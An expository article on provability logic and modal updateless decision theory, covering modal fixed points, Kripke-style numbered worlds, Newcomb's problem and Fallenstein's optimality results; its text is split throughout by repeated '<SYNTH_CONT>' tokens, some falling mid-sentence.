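In *A primer on provability logic* (2014), Fallenstein recommends not memorising GL's axioms, since this correspondence lets us show that GL proves a formula by arguing that PA proves the analogous statement for any choice of sentences. We can also use GL to learn what PA proves. This is useful because a computer can determine whether GL proves a given formula, which no computer can do for PA in general. A *closed* formula, one without variables, has only one translation, so GL proves the formula exactly when PA proves that translation.

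### Equations with exactly one solution

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability, so it solves the equation p ↔ ¬□p. Henkin's sentence solves p ↔ □p. On the right-hand side of both equations, p occurs only inside a box. A formula F(p) with this property is *modalized in p*, and a formula is *fully modalized* if all its variables occur only inside boxes.

By the fixed point theorem, **if F(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula H, not containing p, for which GL proves H ↔ F(H).** H contains only variables that occur in F. It is called a *modal fixed point* of F, and it is unique up to provable equivalence in GL. Visser and Litak (2024), in *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb*, trace the theorem to unpublished proofs by Dick de Jongh in 1974 and an independent proof that Giovanni Sambin published in 1976. Claudio Bernardi also proved uniqueness independently.

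The solution to Gödel's equation is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. PA proves this equivalent to G, even though the diagonal lemma builds G out of its own code number and ¬□⊥ doesn't refer to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the general lesson that self-reference of this kind "is not really necessary".

The uniqueness proof is short. Suppose that PA proves A ↔ F(A) and B ↔ F(B), where F is modalized in its variable. If PA also proves A ↔ B, then anything it can prove about A, it can prove about B. F depends on its variable only through what is provable, so F(A) and F(B) have the same truth value, and therefore so do A and B. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves

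□(A ↔ B) → (A ↔ B),

and by Löb's theorem it proves A ↔ B.

The argument also holds when A and B are arbitrary sentences of arithmetic rather than formulas of GL. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) states this version, which is the one we need for programs. A sentence such as "A() = 1" is very long when written out in arithmetic, but if PA proves that it satisfies a modalized equation, PA also proves it equivalent to the short modal solution.

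Existence takes more work, but there is a simple recipe when F contains a single box with p inside it. Write F(p) as B(□D(p)), where D is the part inside the box and B is the part outside. Then:

1. Replace the whole box with ⊤, which gives H₀ = B(⊤).
2. Put H₀ in place of p in the original formula, which gives H = B(□D(H₀)).

For ¬□p, the first step gives ¬⊤, which is ⊥, and the second gives ¬□⊥. For □(p → q), the first step gives ⊤ and the second gives □(⊤ → q), which simplifies to □q.

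To show that H is a fixed point, we need GL to prove that □D(H) and □D(H₀) are equivalent, because F(H) is B(□D(H)) and H is B(□D(H₀)). If □D(H₀) is true, then H has the same truth value as B(⊤), which is H₀. With this in hand, we can prove each direction by reasoning about PA:

- Suppose that PA proves D(H₀). Then it also proves □D(H₀), and therefore H ↔ H₀. So it can put H in place of H₀ and prove D(H).
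- Suppose that PA proves D(H). It also proves that if □D(H₀), then H and H₀ are provably equivalent, and D(H₀) follows from D(H). So PA proves □D(H₀) → D(H₀), and by Löb's theorem it proves D(H₀).

Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, extends the recipe to any number of boxes. We replace each box in turn with ⊤ and solve the resulting equation, which has one box fewer. We then put each solution into the box we removed to find it. The theorem also covers several equations at once, such as p ↔ F₁(p, q) and q ↔ F₂(p, q). We solve the first for p, treating q as a parameter, then substitute the answer into the second and solve that for q.

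A proof that a fixed point exists does not always show how to construct it. Kurahashi and Okawa (2018), in *Effectively constructible fixed points in Sacchetti's modal logics of provability*, contrast Sambin's proof for GL, which gives a procedure for constructing the fixed point, with Sacchetti's proof for certain weaker logics, which gives none. Anyone who wants to know what an agent will do needs the fixed point itself.

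### Why the variable has to be inside a box

Let F(p) be ¬p. A fixed point would be a sentence B for which PA proves B ↔ ¬B, which is a contradiction, so none exists. The corresponding program runs itself and returns the opposite of the result. It never returns anything, because each run starts another. Gödel's equation p ↔ ¬□p has a solution only because a sentence can be true without being provable.

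Without the box, an equation may also have too many solutions. If F(p) is just p, every sentence is a fixed point.

Boxing every occurrence of the variable rules out both problems, though some formulas have fixed points without it. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (2014) cites Albert Visser's result that a fixed point exists whenever all unboxed occurrences of p are positive, meaning roughly that making p true at those places can't make the formula false. This condition doesn't guarantee uniqueness, because the formula p meets it and has more than one fixed point.

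The equation that defines an agent must have exactly one solution, because without a solution there is no agent, and with several the agent's action is undetermined. Barasz and colleagues raise this problem for an earlier approach to cooperation between programs, in which each player's strategy depends directly on the other's output. In many interesting cases, that approach yields several fixed points or none. An agent avoids the problem if it acts on what it can prove about the other player instead of on what the other player does.

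### Four outcomes for one action

Slepnev (2014), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, uses fixed points to describe the simplest possible decision. (The post now carries a date in August 2017, but a comment from 5 November 2014 already links to it.) The action is a sentence A, which is true if the agent acts and false if it doesn't. The outcome is a sentence O, which is true if things turn out well. The agent acts exactly when PA proves that acting implies the good outcome:

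A ↔ □(A → O)

A occurs on the right-hand side only inside a box, so once we specify O, either as a constant or in terms of A, there is exactly one solution.

If O is ⊤, the good outcome happens whatever the agent does. A → ⊤ is a tautology, so PA proves it and proves that it is provable. A is therefore ⊤, and the agent acts.

**O is ⊥.** The good outcome is impossible. A → ⊥ is the same as ¬A, so the equation becomes A ↔ □¬A. Try □⊥ as the solution. We have to check that

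□⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥.

The left-to-right direction holds because if PA proves a contradiction, it proves everything. The right-to-left direction is □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, since ¬□⊥ is the same as □⊥ → ⊥, and this is axiom 3 with ⊥ for X. So A is □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent. This statement is false, so the agent doesn't act.

When O is A, the good outcome happens exactly if the agent acts. A → O then becomes A → A, which is a tautology, so A is ⊤. The agent acts, and the outcome is good.

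**O is ¬A.** The good outcome happens exactly when the agent doesn't act. A → ¬A is logically equivalent to ¬A, so the equation is again A ↔ □¬A, and A is again □⊥. The agent doesn't act, but this time the outcome is good, because O is true when A is false.

| Outcome O | Action A | Is A true? | Is O true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ⊥ | □⊥ | no | no |
| A | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ¬A | □⊥ | no | yes |

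O is true in every case except the one in which, as Slepnev puts it, O is false "by fiat". This pattern is what he calls logical causality. The outcome comes out as the agent would want, although nothing in the set-up is a cause in the ordinary sense. He compares the situation to 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, where it makes no sense to say that one truth causes the other. (In a comment on the post, Abram Demski objected that the name suggests counterfactuals about any mathematical fact, such as π being 3, and not only about actions.)

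The dependence of O on A is easy to miss when we write both out in full. When O is ¬A, for example, A is a long sentence about natural numbers, and O is a slightly longer sentence that contains A. Like the universe program, O has no variable we could set to a different action. The two are connected because A contains the code number of O.

We can say more about this agent by using the fixed point of □(p → q), which we found to be □q. The uniqueness result for arithmetic allows us to put any sentence in place of q, including one that contains A. It follows that, whatever O is, PA proves

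A ↔ □O.

The agent acts exactly when PA proves the good outcome. Since PA is sound, O is true whenever A is true. If A is false, O may be true or false, as the table shows.

Although the agent acts only when the good outcome O is provable, O may be provable only because the agent acts. If O is A, the equation A ↔ □O becomes Henkin's equation, A ↔ □A, and Löb's theorem implies that the agent acts. If the agent instead acted exactly when O was *true*, the equation would be A ↔ A, which leaves the action undetermined.

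### Evaluating a formula with numbered worlds

We can compute the fixed point instead of guessing it and checking the guess. The computation uses a line of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Ordinary connectives work as usual within each world, and **□X is true at world n if X is true at every world below n.** For example, □X is true at world 3 if X is true at worlds 0, 1 and 2. Every boxed formula, including □⊥, is true at world 0 because there are no worlds below it.

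If p ↔ F(p) with F modalized, the value of p at a world depends only on boxed formulas, whose values depend only on lower worlds. So we can start at world 0 and work upwards without circularity. This also shows why the box is necessary. With p ↔ ¬p, we would need to know the value of p at a world to compute that same value.

Take the case in which the good outcome happens exactly if the agent refrains, so that O is ¬A and A ↔ □(A → O):

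| World | A, which is □(A → O) | O, which is ¬A | A → O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | false |
| 1 | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | true | true |

At world 0, the box is true because no world lies below world 0, so A is true, O is false, and the implication A → O fails. World 0 lies below every other world, so this failure makes the box, and therefore A, false at all of them. The formula □⊥ is also true only at world 0, so A is equivalent to □⊥.

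Now take the case in which O is A:

| World | A, which is □(A → O) | O, which is A | A → O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true |
| 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | true | true | true |

Here the implication never fails, so the box stays true at every world, and A is ⊤.

To find out whether a closed formula is true of the natural numbers, we look at its value at all sufficiently high worlds. This works because every closed formula is equivalent to a finite combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, using only "and", "or" and "not". The formula □⊥ is true only at world 0, □□⊥ only at worlds 0 and 1, and each further box adds one world. If PA is sound, all of these formulas are false of the natural numbers. Each is also false at all sufficiently high worlds, so the combination has the same value there as it does for the natural numbers. In the first table, A is false and O is true at all sufficiently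 high worlds, which agrees with what we derived by hand.

The same tables show what PA can prove. In 1971, Segerberg proved that GL is complete for finite trees of worlds, in which each world sees every world above it on its branches. A closed formula has the same value at any two worlds whose longest upward paths have the same length, so a single line of worlds can replace all the trees. PA therefore proves a closed formula exactly when the formula is true at every world. When O is A, PA proves that the agent acts. When O is ¬A, the agent refrains, but PA can't prove that it refrains, because ¬A is false at world 0.

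If the formula has k boxes, its values settle by world k, so we can stop there. As we go up the line, a box can change from true to false but never back, because a higher world sees every world that a lower one sees. If no box changes from one world to the next, nothing changes after that. Arbital uses this to solve Gödel's equation, p ↔ ¬□p, in two steps. At world 0, □p is true, so p is false. At world 1, □p is false, so p is true, and the only box can't change again. The solution is true everywhere except at world 0, so it is ¬□⊥.

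World 0 can affect what the agent does. It corresponds to PA with the false axiom □⊥ added, under which PA proves everything. Suppose the good outcome requires both that the agent act and that PA be consistent, so that O is A ∧ ¬□⊥. PA is in fact consistent, so the good outcome depends only on whether the agent acts. But A is true and O is false at world 0, which is accessible from every higher world, so A is false from world 1 onwards. The agent doesn't act, and it misses an outcome that seems to have been available. The agent can use the dependence of O on A only if that dependence is provable, which requires it to hold at every world, including those where false statements about PA hold.

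### From a program to a formula

Nothing so far has involved a program, but the agents of the previous section were programs that used a halting oracle to find out what PA can prove. In *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a follow-up to Slepnev's post, Fallenstein shows how to translate such a program into a modal formula. The example has two actions and two payoffs:

```
def U():
    return 10 if A() == a1 else 5

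def A():
    for each action x, first a1 and then a2:
        if PA proves "A() = x → U() = 10":
            return x
    return a2    # neither test succeeded
```

The agent refers to its own code by quining. It looks for an action that provably yields 10, and takes a2 if it finds none. PA can also express statements about programs with oracles. Fallenstein uses an arithmetical relation Run(m, n), which is true exactly when the program with code number m halts and returns n. "A() = a1" is shorthand for a sentence of this form.

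Let a stand for the sentence "A() = a1" and u for "U() = 10". Two equivalences follow from the code, and PA can prove both.

1. From the code of U: u ↔ a, because U returns 10 exactly if the agent takes a1.
2. From the code of A: a ↔ □(a → u), because the agent takes a1 exactly if the first test succeeds. The second test makes no difference, since the agent takes a2 whether it succeeds or fails.

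Substituting the first equivalence into the second gives a ↔ □(a → a). This is the case in which O is A, and its solution is ⊤. By the uniqueness result for arithmetic, PA proves that "A() = a1" is equivalent to ⊤. So the agent takes a1 and gets 10, and we have determined this without running the program or searching for any of the proofs it looks for.

If we swap the payoffs, so that U returns 10 when the agent takes a2, the first equivalence becomes u ↔ ¬a. Substituting gives a ↔ □(a → ¬a), whose solution is □⊥. The agent doesn't take a1, so it takes a2 and again gets 10. This time PA can't prove which action it takes, since proving ¬a would prove that PA is consistent.

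Newcomb's problem gives the same formula as the original example. Let a stand for "the agent takes only the opaque box" and u for "U() = 1,000,000". The universe program calls the agent twice, but the argument only requires PA to prove u ↔ a. If the agent looks for an action that provably yields $1,000,000, as in the original example, its equation is a ↔ □(a → a), and it takes one box. The formula records only which outcomes go with which actions, so it stays the same however many times the universe runs the agent, and whether or not one of those runs takes place inside a predictor.

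Programs that ask the oracle more questions are harder to translate by hand, but the method is mechanical. Fallenstein lists every pattern of answers and works out what the program would do for each. The formula for an action is the disjunction of the patterns that lead to it. In the example, the agent asks two questions, so there are four patterns. It takes a1 in the two where the answer to the first question is yes, and the disjunction of these two simplifies to □(a → u), as before. A program with three actions and three outcomes that asked about every pair would ask nine questions, which gives 512 patterns.

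This method works only if the program's behaviour depends solely on which sentences in a fixed list are provable. For example, if an agent chose whichever action had the shorter proof, we couldn't write its behaviour as a modal formula of this kind, because the box shows only whether a proof exists. This excludes some of the agents in the previous section, including those that act on the first proof they receive.

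Only the agent's formula has to be fully modalized. In the example, the universe's formula is simply a, without a box. Fallenstein explains the difference by what each program can do. The universe can run the agent and respond to the result, but the agent can't run the universe it is in, even if it has the source code, because the universe would run the agent again, and so on without end. The agent has to reason about the universe abstractly instead, and the boxes represent this reasoning. The combined equation is still modalized because the universe's formula appears only inside the agent's boxes.

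In a comment on Slepnev's post, Fallenstein turns this into a general definition. Suppose there are m actions and n outcomes, with a variable for each. A *decision theory* is a list of fully modalized formulas F₁, …, Fₘ, one for each action, whose variables stand for the actions and outcomes. A *decision problem* is a list of formulas G₁, …, Gₙ, one for each outcome, whose variables stand only for the actions. The G formulas don't need to be modalized. To find what the theory does in the problem, we substitute the G formulas for the outcome variables in the F formulas and solve the resulting m equations together. The fixed point theorem guarantees exactly one solution. Modal UDT is one choice of the F formulas, which tells the agent to take the first action it finds that provably implies the best attainable outcome.

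## When does modal UDT choose the best action?

The fixed point theorem guarantees that a modal decision theory takes exactly one action in any modal decision problem, but that action may be a bad one. For example, always taking the first action is a modal decision theory, with ⊤ as the formula for the first action and ⊥ for all the others. But Fallenstein proved that for each problem in a large class, we can add a true axiom to PA that lets modal UDT do as well as any agent could.

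### A universe with a slot for an agent

The full definitions of a decision problem and a decision theory add conditions to the ones in Fallenstein's comment. GL has to prove that exactly one action formula is true and that exactly one outcome formula is true. Otherwise an agent might take two actions at once, or a universe might produce no outcome. We also number the outcomes from best to worst. If the agent values several outcomes equally, we join their formulas with "or" and treat them as one outcome. In the discussion under Slepnev's post, Demski noted that an outcome can also stand for an expected value, so problems that involve chance fit the definition as long as we know the exact probabilities.

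A *modal agent* is a list of closed action formulas, and a *modal universe* is a list of closed outcome formulas. A decision problem G is then a universe with a slot for an agent, and a decision theory F is an agent with a slot for a universe. When we put the two together, we get two sets of equations:

A ↔ F(A, U)
U ↔ G(A)

Each line is shorthand for one equivalence per formula. As before, substituting the second line into the first gives an equation with exactly one solution A, up to provable equivalence. U is also unique, because in GL we can replace any part of a formula with a provably equivalent one. The pair (A, U) is the *joint fixed point* of the theory and the problem.

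Only F's variables have to be inside boxes. Barasz and colleagues place the same restriction on their modal agents, which prove things about an opponent instead of a universe.

### The search as a formula

Modal UDT is Soares and Fallenstein's top-down search, written as a list of modal formulas. For each outcome, from best to worst, the agent checks each action in order for a proof that the action implies the outcome. It takes the first action that has such a proof. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes the default action.

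With m actions and n outcomes, the search makes at most mn tests, and each test is a boxed formula. The formula for action i is true if one of the tests for action i succeeds and every earlier test fails. The formula for the default action is also true if every test fails.

Slepnev's version first collects all the provable implications and then picks the best, which gives the same choice. His 2011 agent kept only one utility per action. Fallenstein suggested that this was why it needed a chicken rule, while an agent that tests every pair of action and utility gets the same protection from the search.

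With two actions and two outcomes, we need only two letters. Let a mean that the agent takes the first action and ¬a that it takes the second. Let u mean that the good outcome occurs and ¬u that the bad one does. The agent tests a → u, then ¬a → u, then a → ¬u, then ¬a → ¬u. If the second action is the default, this gives Slepnev's formula:

a ↔ □(a → u) ∨ (¬□(¬a → u) ∧ □(a → ¬u))

The agent takes the first action if that action provably leads to the good outcome. It also takes the first action if neither action provably leads to the good outcome but the first provably leads to the bad one. The fourth test doesn't affect the choice, because the agent takes the second action whether that test succeeds or fails.

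The simpler equation a ↔ □(a → u), which we solved for four different outcomes, is the first half of this formula. Of those four cases, the second half changes the agent's action only in the hopeless one, where u is ⊥. The simpler agent refrains there, while modal UDT finds that acting provably leads to the bad outcome, finds nothing better, and acts, though the outcome is bad either way.

### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent

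Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by running the agent's program, so the opaque box is full if and only if the agent takes one box. Let a mean that the agent takes one box. There are four conceivable outcomes:

| Outcome | What it requires | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | two-boxing and a full box | ¬a ∧ a, which is ⊥ |
| $1,000,000 | one-boxing and a full box | a ∧ a, which is a |
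| $1,000 | two-boxing and an empty box | ¬a ∧ ¬a, which is ¬a |
| $0 | one-boxing and an empty box | a ∧ ¬a, which is ⊥ |

The first and last outcomes are impossible, but we leave them on the list to see whether they cause trouble. For each outcome, the agent tests one-boxing first. We can find its action using the numbered worlds, where a boxed formula is true at a world if the formula inside is true at every lower world.

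| World | First test that succeeds | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-boxing → $1,001,000 | one box | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | two-boxing → $1,001,000 | two boxes | $1,000 |
| 2 | one-boxing → $1,000,000 | one box | $1,000,000 |
| 3 and above | one-boxing → $1,000,000 | one box | $1,000,000 |

At world 0, every test succeeds because there are no lower worlds, so the agent acts on the first test and takes one box. It gets $1,000,000 there rather than $1,001,000.

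At world 1, the agent checks only world 0. The implication from one-boxing to $1,001,000 is false there, but the implication from two-boxing to $1,001,000 is vacuously true because the agent doesn't take two boxes at world 0. So at world 1 the agent takes two boxes and gets $1,000.

At world 2, both tests for $1,001,000 fail, the first because of world 0 and the second because of world 1. The agent then tests whether one-boxing implies $1,000,000. This implication holds at worlds 0 and 1, so the agent takes one box. The three tests give the same results at every higher world, since the implication never fails.

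What actually happens is what holds at all sufficiently high worlds, so the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. If it tested two-boxing first, it would take two boxes at world 0 and one box at every later world, so the order of testing doesn't change its actual action.

The impossible top prize does affect what PA can prove. When the list began with $1,000,000, PA could prove that the agent takes one box. Now it can't, because "the agent takes one box" is equivalent to □□⊥ → □⊥, which is false at world 1 and true everywhere else. The formula means that if PA proves its own inconsistency, then it is inconsistent. This is true, but PA can't prove it. PA can't rule out that it is consistent but proves itself inconsistent, and in that case the agent would take two boxes. The spurious implication at world 1 does no damage because it is false there, so it can't be proved at any higher world.

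This kind of calculation is easy to get wrong by hand, so Fallenstein and Soares added modal UDT to an existing Haskell program that evaluates modal agents in the same way. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes the original program as sound for agents whose proof searches have no length limit, and efficient enough to run tournaments between dozens of them.

### When only the action counts

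Slepnev's "fair" problems, whose outcome depends only on the agent's action, are also called *extensional*. Fallenstein's formal version is *provable extensionality*, which requires GL to prove

(a ↔ b) → (G(a) ↔ G(b)),

where a and b are the action lists of any two agents. If the two agents take the same action, they get the same outcome. In the numbered worlds, this means that the outcome at a world depends only on the agent's action at that same world.

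If all the action variables in G occur outside the boxes, the condition is a propositional tautology, so GL proves it. One example is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent.

It may seem that every problem must pass, since GL lets us swap equivalent formulas even inside boxes. Fallenstein gives an example to show why this is wrong. The swap is allowed only when GL *proves* the two formulas equivalent, and formulas can be equivalent in fact without being provably so. Suppose that the good outcome is □a, so the agent gets it if PA proves that the agent acts. Compare two agents, one whose action is ⊤ and another whose action is ¬□⊥. The first always acts. The second acts if PA is consistent, and PA is consistent, so it acts too. For these two agents, provable extensionality would require GL to prove

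(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥).

Since ⊤ and □⊤ are both theorems, this simplifies to ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, which means that if PA is consistent, it proves its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. The first agent gets the good outcome and the second doesn't, even though they do the same thing. So a problem can be unfair in this sense if its predictor relies on proofs about the agent, but not if the predictor merely runs the agent.

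A provably extensional problem can be described by a table that gives the outcome of each action. Let Gⱼ(i) be the closed formula we get from Gⱼ by substituting ⊤ for action i and ⊥ for every other action. It means that an agent that takes action i without reasoning gets outcome j. For each i, Gⱼ(i) is true for exactly one j, which we call f(i). By extensionality, every agent that takes action i gets f(i), so the best outcome any agent can get is the best one in the table.

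The agent may still be unable to work out every entry in the table, because the entries are closed formulas about provability and PA can't settle all of them. In the earlier problem where the good outcome is a ∧ ¬□⊥, acting leads to the good outcome, but PA can't prove it. Modal UDT with PA alone proves nothing useful about acting. Its search ends when it proves that refraining leads to the bad outcome, so it refrains and gets that outcome.

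### The optimality theorem

In Fallenstein's theorem, the agent gets the missing information as an extra axiom. **For every provably extensional problem, there is a true closed formula φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA + φ, gets the best outcome that any modal agent can get in that problem.** Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran had already proved a more complicated version for agents that search only up to a fixed proof length.

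The new search can still be expressed in GL. PA + φ proves X exactly when PA proves φ → X, so we can replace each test □X with □(φ → X). All the variables remain inside boxes, so the joint fixed point still exists and is unique.

For φ, we take the true table itself. It is the conjunction, over all the actions i, of the formulas which state that action i leads to outcome f(i). In the notation above, φ is

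G_f(1)(1) ∧ G_f(2)(2) ∧ … ∧ G_f(m)(m).

Let j\* be the best outcome in the table and i\* the first action that leads to it. The proof has two halves. First, the search can't miss i\*:

1. PA + φ proves that if the agent takes i\*, its list of actions matches that of an agent which takes i\* without reasoning.
2. By provable extensionality, PA + φ proves that the two agents then get the same outcome.
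3. By φ, that outcome is j\*. So PA + φ proves that taking i\* implies j\*, and the search stops there if it hasn't stopped already.

Second, the search can't stop too early. Suppose that it stops at an earlier test, because PA + φ proves that some action i implies some outcome j. The agent then takes i. PA is sound and φ is true, so everything that PA + φ proves is true, and the agent really gets j. There are two ways for the test to be earlier:

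- If j is better than j\*, the agent has got a better outcome than any agent can get, which is impossible.
- If j is the same as j\* and i comes before i\*, then i is an earlier action that leads to j\*, but i\* was supposed to be the first.

So the agent takes i\* and gets j\*. Slepnev had used the second half of this argument in a small example with two switches, where the good outcome occurs only if the first is on and the second is off. If the agent found a proof that some other setting leads to the good outcome, it would choose that setting, and the proof's conclusion would be false.

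In the problem where the good outcome is a ∧ ¬□⊥, the entry for acting is ⊤ ∧ ¬□⊥ and the entry for refraining is a tautology, so φ simplifies to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. With this axiom, the agent's first test succeeds, so it acts and gets the good outcome that it missed with PA alone.

In Newcomb's problem, the table contains no modal operators (□), and PA alone proves φ. Modal UDT therefore needs no extra axiom, as we found by calculation.

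The second half of the proof requires φ to be true, not just consistent with PA. Suppose we give the Newcomb agent the false axiom □⊥. PA + □⊥ proves that PA proves everything, so it also proves that the agent's first test succeeds and that the agent takes one box. It therefore proves that the agent doesn't take two boxes, and so it proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. It doesn't prove that one-boxing yields $1,001,000, because it is consistent and proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. The real agent's first test therefore fails and its second succeeds, so it takes two boxes and gets $1,000.

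### How much does the axiom give away?

The theorem can look like a cheat, because we worked out what each action leads to, added the answers to the agent's axioms, and then credited the agent with choosing the best action. Slepnev had made a similar point about his own approach. He suggested that the fair deterministic problems are those in which every action provably implies some outcome, and observed that on these problems his approach "obviously gives the right answer".

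The theorem is trivial as a claim about how agents learn what their actions lead to, but knowing the table isn't enough to make an agent choose well. In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves the whole table, but an agent with a badly ordered search still acts on a spurious implication. The theorem shows that modal UDT can't fail in this way in any provably extensional problem, regardless of the number of actions or the order in which it tests them.

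The axiom describes what happens to agents that take a fixed action without reasoning, so it also contains no information about the agent's own choice. Modal UDT has to connect these facts to itself, and provable extensionality allows it to do so. If the problem is extensional but GL can't prove that it is, the first half of the proof fails at step 2.

One might also object to the theorem's standard of success, because it compares the agent with other agents, while the agent itself decides by comparing what would follow from its own possible actions. Fallenstein draws this distinction in *Third-person counterfactuals* and concedes that whether a different action by the same agent would have turned out better "seems to be what we really care about". The comparison with other agents is easier to make precise, because each of them actually takes its action and no one has to imagine a contradiction.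 In an extensional problem, every agent that takes action i gets f(i), so f(i) is also a reasonable candidate for what this agent would have got by taking i. In other problems, different agents can get different outcomes from the same action, so there is no such table of outcomes.

### Matching a rival whose choice is provable

Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version of the theorem, and Fallenstein wrote out the proof. This version covers any modal decision theory T and any provably extensional problem. If φ is true, and PA + φ proves which action T takes and which outcome it gets, then modal UDT with PA + φ gets an outcome at least as good as T's.

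The proof is much like the one above. Suppose that T takes action i and gets outcome j. PA + φ proves this, and by extensionality it also proves that any agent that takes i gets j. PA + φ therefore proves that if modal UDT takes i, it gets j, so the search stops at this test or an earlier one. Either way, the search has found an implication to an outcome at least as good as j, and because PA + φ is sound, the agent gets that outcome.

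The agent departs from T if it can prove that another action leads to a better outcome. It also doesn't need to know the whole table. If T always takes the best action i\*, the axiom only has to state that i\* leads to j\*, and modal UDT is then optimal even if it can prove nothing about the other actions. This makes the result somewhat less trivial, though the agent still needs to know the outcome of the best action.

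The stronger version also implies that when another theory beats modal UDT in a provably extensional problem, either the winner's action or its outcome is unprovable from modal UDT's axioms. If we added the missing fact to those axioms, modal UDT would do at least as well as the winner.

### Axioms that only assert consistency

So far, the axiom depends on the details of the problem, but Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff, another co-author of *Robust Cooperation*, found that it doesn't have to. For any provably extensional problem, modal UDT is optimal if we add the axiom ¬□ᵏ⊥ for a large enough k, where □ᵏ⊥ is ⊥ with k boxes in front of it.

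These axioms concern only provability in PA, not actions, outcomes or payoffs. The axiom ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. The axiom ¬□□⊥ means that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, or equivalently that PA remains consistent when we add the axiom that it is consistent. Each further box repeats this step. All the axioms are true if PA is sound, and each implies those with fewer boxes.

They are enough because every closed formula of GL has its true value at all sufficiently high worlds. Since □ᵏ⊥ is true only at the first k worlds, adding ¬□ᵏ⊥ to PA rules those worlds out. If a formula has its true value from world k onward, then PA + ¬□ᵏ⊥ proves it if it is true and refutes it if it is false. The entries in the table are closed formulas, so a large enough k lets the agent prove every true entry, and the optimality theorem applies. Fallenstein and Herreshoff at first knew this fact about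 closed formulas only as an unpublished folk theorem, but it turned out to be in George Boolos's textbook on provability logic.

To see why one consistency axiom may not be enough, suppose that a universe rewards an agent for predicting the Newcomb agent above. Action 1 gets the good outcome if the Newcomb agent takes one box, and action 2 gets it if the Newcomb agent takes two. We know that the Newcomb agent takes one box, so action 1 is the right answer. But the formula for one-boxing, □□⊥ → □⊥, is false at world 1. The table shows what modal UDT does with three different sets of axioms:

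| World | Right action | PA alone | PA + ¬□⊥ | PA + ¬□□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 and above | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With PA alone, the agent has to consider world 1, where it takes action 1 and is wrong. It therefore can't prove that action 1 leads to the good outcome, so it takes action 2, the only action with a provable outcome. Adding ¬□⊥ removes world 0 from the search but leaves world 1, so the agent still takes action 2. Adding ¬□□⊥ removes both. The first remaining world is world 2, where the Newcomb agent has settled on one box. Action 1 leads to the good outcome there and at every higher world, so the agent takes action 1.

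A closed formula with k boxes settles by world k, so ¬□ᵏ⊥ is enough for every provably extensional problem whose table entries contain at most k boxes each. A larger k also works. The formula □□⊥ → □⊥ contains two different boxed formulas, □⊥ and □□⊥, so two boxes were enough in the example. Fallenstein also checked that the result should carry over to a version of modal UDT that uses the chicken rule.

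This answers the charge of triviality better than anything in the original theorem. Someone who adds ¬□ᵏ⊥ to the agent's axioms needs to know only how complicated the problem is, not what any action leads to. But the result depends heavily on how limited the modal language is. Every closed formula of GL is equivalent to a Boolean combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, so an agent in this setting can only be missing facts about iterated consistency. A universe program written in full arithmetic could make its payoff depend on some other sentence that PA can't settle, and adding ¬□ᵏ⊥ might not settle it, however large k is.

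Even within the modal language, no single k is enough for every problem. For any k, one can construct a problem that uses more boxes than the agent's axiom covers to predict that agent's action, and that rewards the opposite action.

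## Which decision problems defeat modal UDT?

A decision problem can defeat any decision theory by predicting what the theory will do and giving a higher payoff for doing something else. The LessWrong user drnickbone described several problems of this kind, and Fallenstein formalized them in provability logic as "evil" problems. They are provably extensional, so for each one there is a true axiom that would let modal UDT win, which makes them its mildest failure. The worse failures occur in universes that depend on what someone can prove about the agent. The optimality theorem doesn't cover these universes, and in some of them no axiom helps.

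### Paying more for a different choice

In drnickbone's first example, a transparent box holds $1,000, and a predictor decides what to put in an opaque box by simulating an agent that uses Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) and faces the same problem. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box, and nothing otherwise. A real TDT agent can prove that its choice matches the simulated one, so it takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. A causal agent knows that its choice has no such link to the simulation, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If the transparent box held nearly $1,000,000, the causal agent would get almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

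The universe is defined without reference to the real agent's decision theory. Any other agent can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, but a TDT agent can't, because if it took both boxes, the simulated agent would have taken both too.

Randomizing doesn't help. In another of drnickbone's examples, the agent may take one of ten boxes. The predictor works out how likely a TDT agent is to take each box and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one, choosing the lowest number in a tie. The TDT agent therefore has at most a 10% chance of winning. Its best policy is to take each box with equal probability. The money is then in box 1, and any other agent that works this out can take that box.

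Several readers complained that these descriptions were too loose to support a theorem, since the predictor has to simulate an agent facing a problem that contains the simulation. The fixed point theorem removes this worry. Let T be any modal decision theory with at least two actions and two outcomes. Fallenstein begins with a problem that has two slots, one for the action a of the agent who is playing and one for a prediction b:

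F₁(a, b) = ¬(a ↔ b)
F₂(a, b) = (a ↔ b)

The player gets the best outcome if its action differs from the prediction and the second-best if it matches. All other outcomes are ⊥. The prediction has to be what T does in the finished problem, so we solve the equation

B ↔ T(F(B, B)).

T's formulas are fully modalized, so there is exactly one solution B up to provable equivalence. The evil problem for T is P(a) = F(a, B), with B filled in and a left open. It has the properties we want:

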